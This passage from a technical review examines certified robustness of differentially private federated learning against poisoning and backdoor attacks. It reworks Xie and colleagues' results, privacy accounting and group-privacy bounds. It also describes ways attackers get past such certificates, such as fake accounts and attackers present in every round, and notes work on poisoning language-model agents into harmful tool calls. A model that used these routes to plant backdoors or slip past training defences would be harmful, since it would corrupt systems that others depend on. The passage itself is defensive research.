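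Xie and colleagues attribute the low values to the difficulty of the task. The formula shows why difficulty matters. An image with F_A = 0.8 can have a K of 2 only if ε is below about 0.35, even when δ is 0, so only the easiest images can reach that K under weaker privacy. The least noisy of these models had ε = 0.8781, about six times the best value of 0.1451. Ignoring δ, an image with 95% confidence at ε = 0.8781 would have the same K as one with only 62% confidence at ε = 0.1451.

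The third dataset, Sent140, consists of tweets labelled positive or negative. Each of the 805 users is a real Twitter account, so the data are naturally uneven. Training ran for three rounds with ten users per round, using a two-layer recurrent network on top of pretrained word vectors. K was largest at ε = 0.2238, with σ = 4.

That result is weak evidence of useful robustness. Guessing would get about half of the tweets right, and accuracy was only 64.33% without noise and 55.28% at σ = 3. Xie and colleagues list no accuracy for σ = 4, but it is unlikely to be higher than at σ = 3. The reported ε also hardly changes between σ = 3 and σ = 5, which is an artefact of the privacy accounting.

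The results on tweets show a weakness in choosing a noise level by the largest K. The largest K depends on a few test inputs at the extreme, so it can rise while the model gets worse on all the others. Certified accuracy at a fixed k is a better criterion because it counts all the test inputs.

### Uneven data

In a real network, one user may hold mostly zeros and another mostly ones. Xie and colleagues simulated this on the images by drawing each user's share of the data from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. Smaller values of its parameter α make both the labels and the amounts of data more uneven across users.

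| Division of the data | Best ε, digits | Best ε, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| α = 1 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The largest certifiable number of malicious users fell as the data became more uneven. Xie and colleagues attribute this to less accurate global models, which leave a smaller gap between F_A and F_B. This is consistent with other researchers' earlier finding that the noise added for privacy reduces accuracy more when users' data differ.

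The best ε follows no clear pattern. On the digits, it falls and then rises again. The experiments covered only a few noise levels, so a small difference between two of them could move the optimum a long way, and the individual values should be interpreted cautiously. In practice, an ε tuned on evenly divided data may be wrong for real users.

### Different ways of clipping

The theorem uses only ε and δ, so two algorithms with the same values can be compared by how many predictions they certify. Xie and colleagues compared four ways of clipping. Flat clipping limits the length of a user's whole update, and per-layer clipping limits the length of each layer's part separately. They tested each with a fixed threshold and with a threshold equal to the median length of the updates received.

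Flat clipping with a fixed threshold certified robustness against the largest number of malicious users on the digits, while median clipping did so on the photographs and tweets. Xie and colleagues think the best method varied because typical updates have very different lengths on different datasets, so a given threshold cuts off much more in some cases than in others. The two median versions gave almost identical results on both image datasets.

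Because the median leaks some information about the users, the winning method on two of the three datasets has no strict certificate.

If per-layer clipping allows each of the digit network's four layers an update of length S, the whole update can have length 2S, and the noise has to double to keep ε the same. Xie and colleagues give the same S and σ for flat and per-layer clipping and mention no adjustment. If they made none, the per-layer models had weaker privacy and less certified robustness than reported.

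### Ten classes

Most of the experiments use only two classes. Xie and colleagues also trained models on all ten digits and all ten CIFAR-10 classes, but they needed a larger ε to keep accuracy reasonable, so K, the certified number of malicious users, was small. On CIFAR-10, models with smaller ε were certified against more malicious users, while the digit models again showed a trade-off.

The limit set by δ explains much of this. At ε = 2 and δ = 0.0029, K can't exceed 1.9 however confident the models are. A certificate of that size covers one malicious user added to the honest ones, but not one who replaces an honest user. In these experiments, no ten-class classifier both worked and had a certificate covering more than a user or two.

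### Certified and measured accuracy under attack

To see how real attacks compare with the worst case, Xie and colleagues attacked the private airplane-and-bird models with a backdoor, label flipping and two versions of the optimisation attack. In the backdoor and label-flipping attacks, the attackers multiplied their updates by 100. The predictions were averages over 100 private models.

| ε | No attack | Certified, k = 2 | Certified, k = 3 | Certified, k = 5 | Lowest measured, k = 5 |
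|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7693 | 88.05% | 17.65% | 1.4% | 0% | 86.2% |
| 0.6480 | 87.35% | 28.15% | 4.3% | 0% | 86.2% |
| 0.5346 | 86.45% | 37.75% | 11.45% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 0.3205 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.85% | 0.35% | 83.4% |

The order of the models reverses between the second column and the third. The model with the weakest privacy is the most accurate when nobody attacks, but it certifies the fewest photographs against two malicious users. Lowering ε from 0.7693 to 0.3205 reduces ordinary accuracy by less than three points and raises certified accuracy by more than thirty. On this task, the extra noise is worthwhile for an operator who cares about certificates.

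Certified accuracy is far below measured accuracy. At ε = 0.5346, certified accuracy on the photographs is 37.75% against two malicious users and zero against five. Measured accuracy was at least 85.6% against five malicious users and at least 84.65% against ten.

Xie and colleagues think the gap could mean that stronger attacks exist or that the certificates are too pessimistic. The certificates certainly account for some of it. With two classes, ε = 0.5346 and δ = 0.0029, the formula for K requires a confidence of 89.8% for two changes, 96.5% for three and 99.93% for five. Few blurry photographs will reach 99.93%. The alternative bound derived earlier, which limits the combined confidence in all the other classes, requires only 83.1%, 90.3% and 96.9%, so it would certify more photographs with the same models.

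Clipping and noise also work well against these particular attacks. Plain federated averaging uses neither, and its accuracy under the scaled backdoor fell from 88.08% to 65.73% with two attackers and to 51.17%, about the level of guessing, with ten.

The measured accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the robustness of the method, and the certified accuracy is a lower limit. The gap between them is large. Xie and colleagues did not design an attack specifically to exploit this training algorithm. They computed certified accuracy on clean images, and if they also measured accuracy under attack on clean images, a working backdoor would not show up in the results.

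### The comparison with robust aggregation

The same experiment included six aggregation rules designed to resist malicious updates. Under the scaled backdoor and label flipping, all six kept accuracy at about 86% to 88% with ten attackers, similar to the private models. Under the stronger of the two optimisation attacks, their accuracy fell to between 80.6% and 80.9%, while the private models stayed between 82.35% and 85.25%. Plain averaging had 80.89% accuracy against that attack, so the six rules offered no protection from it.

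Three of the rules (Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan) also need to know how many attackers to expect, which private training doesn't.

The comparison probably favors the private models. Their accuracies come from averaging the predictions of 100 models, which usually improves accuracy, while those of the six rules look like averages over several models tested one at a time. A single set of predictions on 2,000 test photographs must have an accuracy that is a multiple of 0.05%, which is true of all the private accuracies but not of those for the six rules. In a separate experiment with the same ε of 0.5346, individual private models averaged 78.63%, compared with 86.45% for the averaged predictions.

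A single private model should therefore be less accurate than this comparison suggests. A fairer test would give each aggregation rule its own ensemble of 100 models. Without that test, it is hard to separate how much of the private models' resistance comes from differential privacy and how much comes from averaging.

### Attack inefficacy

Stronger privacy consistently increased attack inefficacy. In every user-level and instance-level comparison, Xie and colleagues found that both the certified lower bound on J and the attacker's measured loss rose as ε fell, with no point at which more noise started to weaken the guarantee.

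The digit experiments compared the bound with actual attacks on models with σ = 2.5 and ε between 0.3672 and 0.4344. They varied the share of each attacker's data that was poisoned, the attack type, and the factor by which attackers scaled their updates.

Poisoning a larger share of the data brought the measured J closer to the bound. Scaling the updates by a factor of 50 or 100 made little difference because the server clipped them. Backdoors, distributed backdoors and label flipping had similar effects.

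Xie and colleagues describe the bound as tight when there are few malicious users or when the attack is strong. The claim about few users is weaker than it sounds, because the measured J would stay fairly close to the bound at first even if the attack had no effect. The two are equal by definition when there are no malicious users, and at ε = 0.4344 the first malicious user can lower the bound by only about 35%. The results for heavily poisoned data are better evidence, because there the attack itself brought J close to the bound. With more malicious users, the bound kept falling towards zero but the measured loss did not.

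They also calculated how many attackers are needed to reduce J by a chosen factor. The number rose with the size of the reduction and fell as ε grew, as the corollary predicts.

### Poisoned users and poisoned records

The instance-level experiments simulated a few organisations training together, using ten users who all took part in every round. On the digit dataset, each user took 25 noisy steps per round for three rounds.

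K again peaked at an intermediate level of noise. The peak was at ε = 0.3593 for the digits, where individual models were 99.57% accurate, and at ε = 0.6546 for the photographs, the setting described earlier. More noise lowered accuracy on the digits to 93.30% at ε = 0.2251 and 77.12% at ε = 0.2029.

The digit models are far more accurate than user-level models with similar privacy, which reached only 89.15% accuracy at ε = 0.4187. A single record contributes one clipped gradient among many, so hiding it harms the model less than hiding a user's entire contribution.

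Xie and colleagues then compared the instance-level and user-level certificates on the digits at ε ≈ 0.4. They report that the instance-level models could be certified against up to about 12 poisoned records, and the user-level models against up to about five malicious users. They say five users hold about 1,250 records, so the user-level guarantee covers about a hundred times as many records as the instance-level one.

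The figure of 1,250 images for five users looks wrong. It implies 250 images per user, or 50,000 across all 200 users, which is the size of the full CIFAR-10 training set. MNIST has only about 12,700 training images of zeros and ones, or about 63 per user, so five users hold about 320.

The figure of five users is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which reports a maximum of K ≈ 4 for the digits, at ε = 0.6298. If the models at ε = 0.4187 could certify five users, that would be the best ε. With four users, the number of records falls to about 250.

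The general conclusion still holds after the correction, because 250 or 320 records are far more than 12. Five of 200 users hold 2.5% of the data, while 12 records are less than 0.1% of it.

Comparing user-level and instance-level models at a similar ε makes the user-level models look better than they are. Their δ is 0.0029, 290 times the instance-level δ of 0.00001, so the two do not have the same strength of privacy. The user-level models are also about ten percentage points less accurate, which is a large loss for an operator who expects only a few mislabelled records rather than the poisoning of users' entire datasets.

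The instance-level figure of 12 poisoned records assumes that the averages are known exactly. Once sampling error is included, Hoeffding's inequality with 1,000 models and 99% confidence limits K to about 4.2 at ε = 0.3593, even if every model gives its answer a probability of 1. A statistical guarantee would therefore cover only four poisoned records.

### Few rounds and few users

These experiments support the main finding well enough, since the trade-off appears on three datasets and for both units of privacy, and the formula for K explains it. They support the particular values of ε and K less well. Apart from the tweets, the main results come from small image classifiers that distinguish two classes, and the models in the main comparisons of noise levels trained for at most three rounds.

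The airplane-and-bird models in these comparisons needed only one round of training. Federated models normally need many more, and every round adds to ε. More rounds also let the model learn more, so longer training doesn't necessarily make the certificates worse, but these experiments can't show whether it would. Starting from a network pretrained on public data may be the most promising way to keep the number of rounds low.

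With more users in the network, each round could include more of them, which would allow a smaller ε without the loss of confidence seen here. However, K is the number of malicious users, so the same K would be a smaller share of a larger network.

If a network of a million phones reached ε = 0.1 and δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and its models gave an image 99% confidence, K would be about 23. That is much higher than the 3.4 for a similar image in the digit experiment, but it covers only 0.0023% of the phones, compared with 1.5% of the experiment's 200 users. Someone who can create fake accounts in bulk could easily exceed 23. Covering 1% of the phones at the same confidence would require an ε of about 0.0002.

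### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since certified larger models against poisoning using methods other than differential privacy. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify the text that language models produce. In one experiment, they prove that an attacker who changes up to 0.5% of the training data cannot make an AI agent issue a chosen harmful tool call. Their guarantee comes from a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, and its main drawback is slow generation.

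*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) measures certified accuracy for large pretrained models that adapt to a new task from a few examples. It too compares its method with defences that don't use differential privacy.

Work on privacy-based certificates has used only small datasets. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* reports certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for centrally trained models, usually trained for eight or ten epochs. It lists the loss of accuracy as a limitation that better training methods might reduce.

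In October 2026, Rose and Oprea named four works in their overview of robustness from differentially private training, and only the one by Xie and colleagues concerns federated learning. Nobody appears to have repeated its experiments with a large model or a realistic number of users.

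## Tighter certificates from finer privacy accounting

Part of the gap between certified and measured accuracy comes from the proof rather than the models. The formula for K reduces the whole training algorithm to one pair (ε, δ) and then applies group privacy, a general rule that doesn't take advantage of the specific properties of Gaussian noise or random selection. More careful accounting closes much of this part of the gap without retraining. As before, adding or removing a user counts as one change, and replacing a user counts as two.

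### A floor in the Twitter results

The results on tweets show how much depends on the privacy accountant. Xie and colleagues report ε values of 0.2247, 0.2238 and 0.2234 for noise levels of 3, 4 and 5. ε hardly changed, although two thirds more noise should have lowered it a great deal.

The cause is a term in the Rényi formula that reproduced the published values for the digits. However much noise is added, that formula never gives an ε below ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), where α is the order, a parameter the accountant chooses. For the tweets, δ = 0.000001, so at α = 63 the term is 0.2228, just below all three published values. With α fixed at 63, the formula also reproduces all three to four decimal places, so the accountant almost certainly tried no order above 63.

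If higher orders are allowed, the same formula gives ε of about 0.18, 0.10 and 0.07. For a tweet with expected confidences of 0.6 and 0.4 at σ = 5, K rises from 0.9, which is too low to certify anything, to about 3. The published results therefore understate the robustness of the noisiest models on this dataset. They also make it hard to say which noise level is best, because increasing the noise beyond σ = 3 reduced accuracy but barely lowered the reported ε.

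The problem is milder for the instance-level digit models. With their δ of 0.00001, the reported ε cannot fall below 0.186. Raising σ from 10 to 15 lowered accuracy by about 16 points but reduced the reported ε only from 0.2251 to 0.2029.

### Certificates from Rényi privacy

One way to lose less is to skip the conversion to (ε, δ) and prove the certificate from the Rényi guarantee itself. Rényi differential privacy limits the divergence

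D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α]

between the distributions of models P and Q that come from adjacent datasets. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues combine this with an existing result on Rényi divergence. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of models that vote for the top class and the runner-up. The prediction is certified against one change if the divergence at order α is at most

−ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2η), where η = [(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α))/2]^(1/(1−α))

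Their Theorem 6 extends this to k malicious users, but it misstates a group rule from Mironov's *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017). For a group of 2^c changes, Mironov's rule reduces the order from α to α/2^c and multiplies the divergence bound by 3^c, provided that α is at least 2^(c+1). Xie and colleagues use α/2^k and 3^k for groups of size k, so they appear to have mistaken the exponent c for the group size.

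With plain Gaussian noise, if one change shifts the output by μ standard deviations, the divergence at order α is αμ²/2. A group of k changes shifts the output by up to kμ standard deviations, so the true divergence at a fixed order grows by a factor of up to k². The table compares this factor with those from the two rules.

| Changes k | Direct calculation | Mironov's rule | Rule in Theorem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
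| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 1,296 |
| 8 | 64 | 216 | 1,679,616 |

Theorem 6 is still true because it overstates the divergence, but it is very weak. For a single malicious user, it is weaker than the theorem that Xie and colleagues prove for that case on the same page. They left the Rényi certificates out of their main results because the condition has no simple solution for k. The certificates would also have performed poorly there with this group rule.

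### Gaussian differential privacy

The direct calculation in the table works because the noise is Gaussian. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses Gaussian distributions to define privacy. An observer sees the trained model and must guess whether it came from D or D′. The observer can make two kinds of error, and lowering the rate of one generally raises the rate of the other. Training is μ-Gaussian private if this guess is at least as hard as telling a draw from N(0, 1) from a draw from N(μ, 1).

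Groups are then easy to handle when the algorithm just adds Gaussian noise to a clipped sum. With k changes, the observer has to distinguish N(0, 1) from N(kμ, 1). An event with probability p on the honest data keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − kμ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Its probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ). The same limits hold for averages of scores between 0 and 1, so the prediction stays at A if the floor for F_A is above the ceiling for F_B, which means

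k < (Φ⁻¹(F_A) − Φ⁻¹(F_B)) / (2μ)

To compare this with the basic formula, take the digit classifier's published pair, ε = 0.6298 and δ = 0.0029, and suppose that it described plain Gaussian noise. Such noise satisfies

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

and solving for μ gives about 0.304. For confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, the difference between the two values of Φ⁻¹ is 4.65. Dividing by 0.608 gives 7.6, so the prediction is safe against seven changes. The basic formula gave 3.4.

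For the same noise and votes of 0.99 and 0.01, Theorem 6 certifies two changes, which is fewer than the basic formula does. The Rényi condition with the true factor of k² certifies six, which is more than the basic formula does. Rényi accounting can therefore give a weaker or a stronger certificate, depending on the condition used.

The same improvement applies to attack inefficacy, because dividing a loss between 0 and C̄ by C̄ gives a score between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with J(D) = 0.4, C̄ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4344, the better of the two lower bounds was 0.258 after two changes and 0.043 after five. Plain Gaussian noise with the same ε and δ has μ ≈ 0.226, which raises these bounds to about 0.33 and 0.19.

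These numbers are not certificates for the digit classifier, because the comparison ignores sampling. Its training selects a random tenth of the users in each of three rounds, and the published ε already accounts for the privacy gained from that selection. A sampled algorithm and a plain Gaussian one can agree at one pair (ε, δ) and differ at every other, so that one pair does not determine the guarantee for seven malicious users.

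### Counting the malicious users in a round

Including sampling in the privacy accounting requires knowing how many of the k malicious users the server picks. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu et al., 2023), an early attempt at this, certifies centrally trained models against poisoned records. It treats a group of r records as a single record that enters a batch with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r, the chance that at least one of the r is sampled.

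*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* found a mistake in this argument. If several poisoned records enter the batch together, their clipped gradients add up and can shift the sum by up to r times the clipping threshold. Liu and colleagues allowed for a shift of only one threshold. The corrected bound divides the noise level by r, so certificates computed with the original bound are too optimistic.

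The correction is safe but crude because it assumes that whenever one member of the group is sampled, all of them are. Suppose ten malicious users join the airplane-and-bird experiment with σ = 6, where the server samples a fifth of the users. On average it samples two of the ten, and it has an 89% chance of sampling at least one. Whenever it samples any of them, the corrected bound assumes that the group shifts the sum by ten times the clipping threshold.

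Two works from 2024 count the participants properly. Ganesh did so in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians Mechanisms*, and Schuchardt and colleagues did so in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*. If each of k added users joins a round independently with probability q, the number who join follows a binomial distribution, and j of them can shift the sum by at most jS. In units of S, the worst case is telling

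N(0, σ²) from Σⱼ C(k, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(k−j) · N(j, σ²)

The airplane-and-bird models trained for a single round, so this comparison is enough to certify them. If σ = 6, q = 0.2, and a photograph has F_A = 0.9 and F_B = 0.1, the worst case is that the models choose A exactly when the noisy sum is below some value t. On honest data that happens 90% of the time, so t is 1.28 × 6 ≈ 7.69. Each added user raises the average sum by 0.2, and F_A falls to one half once the median of the sum reaches 7.69. That takes 39 added users, so the photograph is certified against 38.

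With the published ε of 0.1451, the basic formula certifies only seven changes. The exact ε for one added or removed user at the same δ is about 0.036, a quarter of the published value, and using it in the basic formula raises the number to 23. Counting participants instead of applying group privacy raises it further, to 38. The largest loss therefore came from the Rényi accountant rather than from group privacy. When α stops at 63, that accountant cannot give an ε below 0.094 at δ = 0.0029.

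The gain matters more for photographs on which the models are unsure, because few photographs are likely to reach 90% confidence with models this noisy. With F_A = 0.7, the certificate grows from two changes to 15. Allowing for sampling error, with 1,000 models and a Hoeffding margin of 0.048, reduces the 38 changes certified at F_A = 0.9 to 31.

These figures assume that the server selects each user independently, whereas Xie and colleagues always select exactly 40. Even so, accounting appears to have limited the published certificates for photographs more than noise did. The reported trade-off between privacy and certified accuracy is also somewhat doubtful, because the basic method overstates ε by different amounts at different noise levels. With exact accounting, a different noise level could be best.

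### Privacy profiles

Most training runs last many rounds, and a single comparison of two distributions on a line is not enough to analyze them. The 2026 paper on the primal-dual perspective handles this case with privacy profiles. An algorithm's privacy profile is the function δ(ε) that gives, for each ε, including negative values, the smallest δ for which the algorithm is (ε, δ)-private.

The "primal" view is the observer's curve of error rates, and the "dual" view is the profile. The curve is convex, and each pair (ε, δ) gives a straight line below it. A single line therefore leaves a large gap, but the lines from all the pairs together trace the curve exactly.

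To certify a prediction against a given set of changes with profile δ(ε), the paper requires

max_ε e^(−ε) · (F_A − δ(ε)) + max_ε e^(−ε) · (1 − F_B − δ(ε)) > 1

The argument is the same as before, except that the operator can now choose ε to tighten each bound. The first maximum is the highest value of the familiar lower bound (F_A − δ)/e^ε. The second is a lower bound on the confidence in all classes other than B, so one minus it is an upper bound on F_B. The condition thus compares the best lower bound for A with the best upper bound for B. Fixing one positive ε for the lower bound and its negative for the upper bound recovers the condition of Xie and colleagues.

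The profile has to be the one for k changes, and it comes from the binomial mixture. For each training step, Schuchardt and colleagues give a pair of distributions that is at least as easy to tell apart as the step's outputs on any two datasets that differ by r₊ additions and r₋ removals. A binomial number of removed records shifts one distribution to the right, and a binomial number of added records shifts the other to the left.

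The accountant combines the steps using the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an outcome. Losses from separate steps add up, so repeated convolution gives the distribution of the total loss. The paper does this with Google's differential privacy library, which rounds in the safe direction and returns an upper bound on the profile.

An attacker with R changes can divide them between additions and removals in R + 1 ways. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* checks the condition for each division separately and keeps the worst result. Checking once, with the largest δ at each ε over all the divisions, would be quicker but would model an attacker who adds records at one ε and removes them at another, which no real attacker can do.

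In the photograph example, the condition allows up to 38 added users, 41 removed users, or any mixture of 38. Treating additions and removals separately also gives a bound for replaced users directly, since each replacement is one removal and one addition. The photograph is certified against about 20 replacements.

For models trained with noisy clipped gradients, the paper proves that its condition is tight in a "black-box" sense, meaning that if the condition fails, some classifier with the same confidences could change its prediction. A larger certificate would require knowledge of the actual network. It might also use the fact that a prediction depends only on the final model, while the accounting covers every intermediate model.

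The experiments train a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, with σ = 3 and batches of about 128 records. They estimate class probabilities from votes and bound them with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are exact for yes-or-no outcomes, instead of Hoeffding's inequality. After eight passes over the data, the profile method certifies more predictions than Rényi accounting.

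These settings can be used to estimate roughly how many poisoned records a prediction can withstand. At such a low sampling rate, each step behaves like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q, about 1,172 clipping thresholds on CIFAR-10. Eight passes over the data take 3,125 steps, so one record shifts the result by √3,125/1,172, or about 0.048 standard deviations. A prediction with confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 is then safe against just under 50 added or removed records, about 0.1% of the 50,000 in the training set.

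### Poisoned data and an altered test image

Privacy profiles also solve part of the trigger problem. The operator adds Gaussian noise to each test image as well as to the training steps. If the attacker can move the image by a Euclidean distance of at most ρ, then in the worst case the noisy clean and altered images are as easy to tell apart as N(0, σ²) and N(ρ, σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the image noise. The accountant treats this comparison as one more step and adds its privacy loss to the total. The condition then guarantees that poisoned models give an image with a trigger the same label that unpoisoned models give the clean image.

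When every part behaves like Gaussian noise, the total shift is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. In the CIFAR-10 example, with confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, the certificate tolerates a total shift of 2.33 standard deviations. If the attacker doesn't change the test image, the certificate covers about 49 poisoned records. Moving the image by one standard deviation of its noise lowers that number to about 44, and moving it by two lowers it to about 25. If the image moves by more than 2.33 standard deviations, the certificate fails even without poisoning. These numbers assume that the models stay 99% confident on noisy images.

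The certificates cover only faint triggers. In one MNIST experiment, the noise level on the image is 0.2, and the certificate covers changes to the image of up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning six black pixels white changes an image by √6, about 2.4. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a small visible triangle like the one in Xie and colleagues' experiments, and enough noise to certify against it would probably hide the digit.

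The paper also considers poisoning in which the attacker can slightly shift the pixels of some training images but can't replace the images. The operator adds noise to the training images, so a shifted image often looks just like an unshifted one. The theorem multiplies the profile for K removals and K additions by the total variation distance between N(0, σ²) and N(r, σ²), where r is the size of the shift. For r = σ, that factor is 0.38.

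This seems right for a single image but not for several that each move by r. K such images together move by r√K, and the distance between the noisy datasets grows accordingly. With ten images and r = σ, the factor should be 0.89. The certificates for this threat look too strong unless r is read as a limit on the combined shift.

### Random data instead of random training

Rose and Oprea randomize the data. They draw a random subset of the training records, add noise to the features and labels of each record drawn, and train any learner, private or not, on the result. They also add noise to the test input. Averaging over many repetitions gives the confidences.

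The attacker may replace records but not insert or delete them, and there are limits on how many records it can replace and how much it can change features, labels and the test input. Earlier certificates usually handled one or two of these limits, and each new combination needed its own derivation. Rose and Oprea instead use f-divergences, a family of measures of the distance between distributions, to describe what the attacker can achieve. The family includes the hockey-stick divergence, the quantity that defines a privacy profile. Rényi divergence is closely related and easier to add up over independent parts.

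The certification problem then shrinks to three probabilities: those of the top class, the runner-up, and everything else. Write θ for their values on the honest data and ζ for their values after the attack. If every attack keeps the divergence between the distributions of noisy data within τ, the operator solves

minimise ζ_A − ζ_B subject to D(ζ‖θ) ≤ τ

with ζ_A, ζ_B and the remainder adding up to 1. The prediction is certified if the minimum is not negative. Further divergences can be added as further constraints, which can only raise the minimum.

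τ is hard to find because there may be an enormous number of subsets. Rose and Oprea pair each subset of the honest data with the corresponding subset of the poisoned data, then group the pairs that share a bound on their divergence. The total divergence is at most the average of these bounds, weighted by the probability of each group. Often the bound depends only on the number of corrupted records in the subset.

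In a made-up example, the procedure draws 100 records with replacement from 10,000, 50 of them corrupted by an attacker. The draw contains no corrupted record 60.6% of the time, one 30.4% of the time and two 7.6% of the time. The divergence is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. Without noise on the features, any draw with a corrupted record may be completely different, so τ = 0.394 and the prediction is certified only if F_A exceeds F_B by 0.79.

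If we also add Gaussian noise, and the attacker can move each record by at most one standard deviation of that noise, the distance is 0.38 for a draw with one corrupted record and 0.52 for a draw with two. The weighted average falls to 0.165, so a lead of 0.33 is enough. If the attacker can also move the test input by half a standard deviation, even clean draws have a distance of 0.20. The average then rises to 0.30 and the required lead to 0.60.

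A single divergence like this one rarely gives the best certificate. Rose and Oprea note that the full family of hockey-stick divergences characterises the tight certificate, as the privacy profile does for private training. They use their framework to certify models trained on random subsets with Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise, against attackers whose changes are bounded under a wide range of distance measures. They describe these certificates as the first for such attackers.

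### From records to federated users

Except for the Rényi theorems of Xie and colleagues, all these certificates are for central training, where the unit of privacy is a record. They need little change to cover user-level privacy in federated learning, because a round of UserDP-FedAvg has the same form as a step of private central training, with a user's clipped update in place of a record's clipped gradient. Colluding gives users no extra influence within a round, since j users can shift the sum by at most jS however they coordinate.

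The selection of users has to change, because the binomial mixture requires the server to select each user independently. Ganesh also covers batches of fixed size, which is closer to what Xie and colleagues ran, but an operator would have to check that the adjacency relation fits the attack. Existing software can then compute a profile for three rounds or three hundred. Nobody seems to have published such certificates for a federated model.

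At the instance level, the profile method could account for how the poisoned records are spread over users, which group privacy ignores. In InsDP-FedAvg, each user adds independent noise during local training. If that noise acts like plain Gaussian noise, nine poisoned records held by one user shift the result by 9μ. Spread over nine users, they produce nine separate shifts of μ, which combine to √9 · μ = 3μ. Basic group privacy gives 9ε in both cases. An operator who knows that no user, such as a hospital, has more than a few poisoned records could therefore certify many more in total.

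The framework of Rose and Oprea is harder to transfer to federated learning. Their subset stays the same for a whole training run, whereas a federated server selects new users in every round. One malicious user in an early round can affect all later rounds, so the server would have to draw one group of users per run and train only with them. Users' devices would also have to add the noise to features and labels. A malicious user can leave that noise out, so only the random choice of users would protect the model.

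## Attackers outside the guarantee's assumptions

Several published attacks succeed against private federated learning, including one that uses the privacy noise to hide. None of the attacks below contradicts a certificate, because each attacker either has more malicious users or poisoned records than the certificate allows, or does something the proof assumes nobody can do.

### Fake accounts

The simplest way around a certificate is to control more malicious users than it covers. If anyone can register, an attacker can do this by opening more accounts. Clipping limits the influence of each account, but their combined influence can still grow as the attacker adds more.

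Suppose an attacker adds 200 fake accounts to the 200 honest users in the digit experiment with σ = 1.8. On average, ten of the 20 users in each round are then fake, taking places that would have gone to honest users. Together, these ten can push the sum of the updates by 7 in a direction of their choice, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 1.26. A certificate with K ≈ 3.4 is still true but doesn't cover this attack.

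The operator has to keep the number of malicious users below K by other means, such as requiring a separate phone number for each account. An attacker then needs at least K phone numbers to get past the guarantee. In the earlier example of a million phones, K ≈ 23, so about two dozen numbers are enough, and the requirement does little to deter an attack.

Private training can weaken an attack even when there are more attackers than the guarantee covers, although no theorem ensures this. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2022), trained a next-word predictor on the comments of 51,548 Reddit users and made 10% of them malicious. The attackers tried to make the model complete three sentences about London with words of their choice. Without a defence, they succeeded 78%, 80% and 87% of the time. With clipping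 and noise on the server, at ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.00001, they succeeded 42%, 45% and 50% of the time. At those values, the basic formula can't certify even a perfectly confident prediction against more than five changes, and the experiment had about 5,150 attackers.

### Attackers who take part in every round

The privacy accountant assumes that the server chooses participants at random. A malicious user who takes part more often has more influence than the published ε allows for. This could happen if the server picks only from devices that are online, because fake accounts can be online all the time.

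Naseri and colleagues tested an attacker of this kind on handwritten digits. The server used 24 of 2,400 users in each of 300 rounds, always including the attacker. A user chosen at random would take part in about three rounds. If σ were 2, the attacker could shift each round by half a standard deviation, and 300 such shifts combine to about 8.7 standard deviations. The equivalent figure for a user chosen at random is about 0.09.

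The attack therefore broke an assumption of the guarantee, but the defence still cut the backdoor's success rate from 88% to 6% when the server added noise at ε = 3. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from about 92% to 78%.

Clipping alone may explain most of this protection. When Naseri and colleagues clipped updates to a length of 3 and added no noise, the backdoor worked 7% of the time and ordinary accuracy stayed around 90%. Their summary compares private training only with a looser limit of 5, at which the backdoor worked 37% of the time, and this makes the noise look more useful than it was in this test.

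### Without a trusted server

User-level certificates rely on the server to clip updates and add noise. If users don't trust the server with their updates, they have to add the noise themselves.

They can do this with secure aggregation, cryptographic protocols that reveal only the total of the updates to the server. Each participant adds a share of the noise, as the hospitals in Dopamine do. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that secure aggregation also disables every defence that examines individual updates.

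Malicious participants can leave out their share of the noise, but this does little damage. If four of 20 do so, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by about 11%, and the others could each add slightly more to make up for it.

A bigger problem is that the server can no longer clip individual updates, which is also true under Dopamine's encryption. The user-level certificate holds only if the protocol also enforces the limit S on each hidden update.

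Alternatively, each user can add enough noise to protect the update on its own. This is local differential privacy. A randomising algorithm M runs on the user's device, and for any two inputs x and x′ and any report y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

"Local" describes who adds the noise, and the protected unit can still be either a user or a record. In the experiments below, the protected unit is a record, and most of the systems work much like InsDP-FedAvg, in which each user runs private training and the server adds no noise.

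If the unit is a user, the inequality covers a malicious user who feeds false data into M and reports its output, but not one who ignores M and sends a report of their choosing.

### Why local noise magnifies a false report

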